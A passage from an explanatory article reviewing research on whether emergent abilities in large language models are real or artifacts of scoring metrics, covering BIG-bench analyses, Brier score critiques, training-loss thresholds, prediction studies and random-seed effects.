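Wei inferred that further scaling would produce more abilities, an idea he called "super exciting". Schaeffer and colleagues pointed to a more worrying implication, that larger models might acquire dangerous abilities without warning. They then used BIG-bench's scores to argue that many of the jumps came from the scoring rules.

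### Counting jumps by metric

Schaeffer and colleagues could test GPT-3 directly, but several of the other model families were closed to outsiders, so they turned to published results. They reasoned that jumps should appear under every reasonable metric if a model family really gains an ability suddenly, but under only a few metrics if scoring rules create the jumps.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" calculated breakthroughness for each combination of task, metric and model family. Possible emergence appeared under at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics. The paper also checked the cases Wei had labelled by hand, which fell under 4 of the 39 metrics. Two of those metrics, multiple choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of Wei's cases.

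These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because BIG-bench uses some metrics far more than others. If multiple choice grade and exact string match cover most of the results, they would account for most of the jumps even if the choice of metric had no effect. Several of the 39 metrics measure properties such as gender bias, and a sudden rise in one of those would not be a new ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that because BIG-bench often scores the same task with several metrics, a real jump under one metric should also appear under the others. This argument is reasonable, but testing it requires comparing metrics on the same task, and a count across the whole benchmark doesn't do that.

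Zhao and colleagues cite the analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues as showing that 8% of BIG-bench's high-breakthroughness datasets "remain emergent", which appears to be a misreading. The remaining 8% or less are hand-labelled cases scored with other metrics, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not show that the jumps in those cases persist under a different metric.

The count based on breakthroughness also depends on the cut-off, which Berti and colleagues report as 100. They suggest that scores between 20 and 100 could reasonably count as emergent too, but their own counterexample scores only 8.5, below even that range.

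No single cut-off suits every model family. PaLM can never score above 2, yet 42 of the 67 BIG-bench tasks on Wei's list are there because of PaLM. A cut-off can also be too high for short tests. On a test with 100 questions, two models' scores differ by at least one point unless they tie, so even a family whose test scores rose from 0 to 100 would be unlikely to pass a cut-off of 100. These problems don't affect the 92% figure, which comes from the hand labels.

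### The Brier score test

Schaeffer and colleagues chose tasks on which LaMDA's multiple choice grade jumped. When they plotted its Brier score on the same tasks instead, the jumps disappeared. They show four tasks, although Berti and colleagues note that one, on Swahili proverbs, had no jump under the original metric either.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model is better at the task. When a question has more than two options, the Brier score adds up the squared errors on all of them. The first two rows below are Du and colleagues' example, for a test with four options, each correct equally often. The third row is an added case.

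| What the model does | Questions right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives option A a probability of 1 | 25% | 1.5 |
| Always gives each option a probability of 0.25 | 25% (guessing) | 0.75 |
| Gives one option a probability of 1 and is right half the time | 50% | 1.0 |

A model family could move from the first row to the second without learning anything about the questions. Its Brier score would halve, and a plot would show steady progress. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the level of random guessing and don't count a drop in the score as real improvement if the score stays above that level.

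In interpreting the LaMDA plots, Du and colleagues assume that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options. Guessing would then score 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five. Du and colleagues read the plots as showing that only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, and they take this as evidence for emergence.

Their rule is too strict in general. The model in the third row has substantial ability, but its overconfidence gives it a worse Brier score than guessing. This doesn't strengthen the LaMDA result, though, because the smaller models were also near chance on multiple choice grade. Their probabilities were changing smoothly, as Schaeffer and colleagues say, but there is little sign that they were getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because only one model did better than guessing, the plots also can't show how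 quickly the ability would have appeared at sizes in between.

### What Schaeffer and colleagues claimed

The idea that metrics might cause some of the jumps came from BIG-bench. Schaeffer and colleagues credit the BIG-bench team with noticing that accuracy could jump while cross-entropy loss did not, and with discussing whether the metric was partly responsible. They say their own contribution was to turn that discussion into precise predictions and test them.

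They also produced jumps on purpose in image networks. In one experiment, they trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted an image as rebuilt only if its error was below a fixed limit, the score jumped in a way that resembled BIG-bench's curve for periodic elements. This proves that a scoring rule can create such a curve, but it doesn't prove that the scoring rule created the curve for periodic elements.

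Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be products of the analysis, but they accept that others might be genuine, despite the word "mirage" in their title. They also say that the best metric arguably depends on what people want from a model.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that, with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, some curves might jump by chance. It puts the total at about a million, but its figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics per task and 10 families multiply to 88,000. Even that is probably far too high, because 39 is the number of preferred metrics across the whole benchmark, not for each task. If each task had two metrics, there would be 4,400 combinations. If noise produced a convincing jump in one curve out of every thousand, about four of the 4,400 would be false alarms.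 That could explain a few of the 67 entries on Wei's list, but not most of them.

### Training loss instead of model size

Du and colleagues also proposed plotting scores against training loss, the average cross-entropy loss on the text a model learns from. Model size alone is a poor measure of how much a model has learned, because learning also depends on the amount of training text. Training loss reflects both.

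"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports tests of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 12 datasets, repeated about every 43 billion tokens of training. On eight datasets, scores rose from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until their loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematics word problems. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size.

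Du and colleagues also found the threshold on the two exams when they measured the probability of the correct option, or compared the Brier score with that of guessing. They then took four BIG-bench tasks from Wei and colleagues' work and tested three of them, again finding a point at which scores began to rise. They left out the fourth, figure-of-speech detection, because its test set was too small and its scores too noisy.

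A threshold in loss could explain why different model families improve at different sizes, since a small model trained on more text can reach the same loss as a larger one. Du and colleagues cite Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute. They attribute this to LLaMA's larger and better-filtered training text.

After the threshold, however, scores on the four datasets rose gradually. This fits Wei and colleagues' basic definition, because the ability is absent in some models and present in others, but it is not the almost instant change that Schaeffer and colleagues dispute. The two groups are partly arguing about different things, the first about whether improvement has a starting point and the second about how steep it is.

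The figure of 2.2 also applies only to Du and colleagues' models. Loss depends on the training text and how a developer splits it into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 would mean something different for PaLM or GPT-3. Extending the flat part of a curve would not show where the rise begins, either.

### Can anyone predict the jumps?

The metric explanation has a similar gap. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which metrics will show a sudden improvement, or when.

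Ye and colleagues trained their neural network on BIG-bench's past results to predict a model's score from its family, its number of parameters, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. They held back some of the 56,143 records for testing and measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

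When the researchers hid records at random, R² was above 0.95 and the typical error was below 5 points on a 100-point scale. This test was fairly easy because the network might have to predict a model's score with two worked examples after seeing its scores on the same task with one and three. In the hardest test, they hid every record that combined certain model families with certain tasks. R² fell to 0.86, even though the network could still learn from the same families on other tasks and from other families on the same tasks.

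In the random test, R² was 0.94 on tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent and 0.95 on the rest. The small difference suggests that jumps are at least partly predictable, but an overall measure can hide large errors. A network that was exactly right on 99% of records and 50 points off on the other 1% would have a typical error of 5 points by the measure Ye and colleagues use. Their network's predictions also tended to be too high in the harder tests, and it sometimes predicted jumps that did not happen.

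Even the predictor's success on modified arithmetic probably relied on related training records. Ye and colleagues say their experiments mainly test interpolation, where every model family and task in the test also appears somewhere in the training records. Wei and colleagues' claim is about extrapolation from small models to larger, untested ones. Ye and colleagues also found that scores for larger models were harder to predict, which suggests that the next larger model's scores would be hard to forecast.

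### Luck in training

Anyone who forecasts from past scores also assumes that a second training run would give much the same result. Zhao and colleagues' experiments with different random seeds give reason to doubt this. Besides the counting experiments described earlier, they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

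As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. A developer who trains one model at each size will quite likely see a failure followed by a success, and the curve will jump even though the chance of success has only doubled.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by its highest token loss, which changes smoothly as the model's probabilities change, so the split did not come from exact-match scoring. On MMLU, the loss on the correct answers also formed separate clusters across seeds. These results are evidence against the view that a continuous metric will always smooth out a jump.

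Training loss formed a single smooth cluster in the same comparison, which is hard to reconcile with Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same loss perform alike. But the experiments differ a lot. Zhao and colleagues used partly reset networks and worked near the point where their models could only just learn the task. Du and colleagues trained only a few large models, so they had little chance to see runs diverge.

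Model size still matters in Zhao and colleagues' account. In the counting task, single-layer models of every width tested failed on the longer sequences. The random seed also mattered less in bigger models. The MMLU scores that split into two groups came from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, while a model with 1.5 billion, trained on the same mix of text, consistently scored around chance or better. Zhao and colleagues used BIG-bench's indices but did not retrain any of its models, so nobody knows how many of the 2022 jumps would recur with another seed.

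*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends the idea to Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The researchers studied ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They found that abilities appeared abruptly, at random points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns a task needs. An attention pattern determines which earlier tokens the model draws on to predict the next one. The Pythia models are closer to ordinary language models than the ones Zhao and colleagues built for counting and addition, but far smaller than those that produced most of Wei's list.

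### Evidence from thousands of models

Comparing many models from different developers also reduces the effect of luck. Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024) argue in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* that claims about emergence rest on too few models. They fitted curves of score against size for 1,186 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, while allowing for differences in design and training method.

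In 2025, Sun and Wang added 4,569 models tested on six harder benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard. Berti and colleagues report that none of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition. The curves rose and fell in waves, and beyond a certain model size the gains became unpredictable. Sun and Wang call this pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

The large sample makes it less likely that a few unusual models determined the result, but it is poorly suited to finding jumps like those in BIG-bench. If one model family's scores jump at 7 billion parameters, another's at 13 billion and a third's at 70 billion, a curve through all of them will rise gradually. The statistical method also fits smooth curves, which tend to blur sudden changes. Only about 2% of the models in the 2024 data fell in the highest size group, from 35 to 80 billion parameters, while most of the BIG-bench jumps on Wei's list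 appeared in models with more than 100 billion.

Jumps on individual tasks are also hard to see in benchmark averages. A 50-point jump on one of BIG-Bench Hard's 23 tasks would raise the benchmark's average by only about 2 points.
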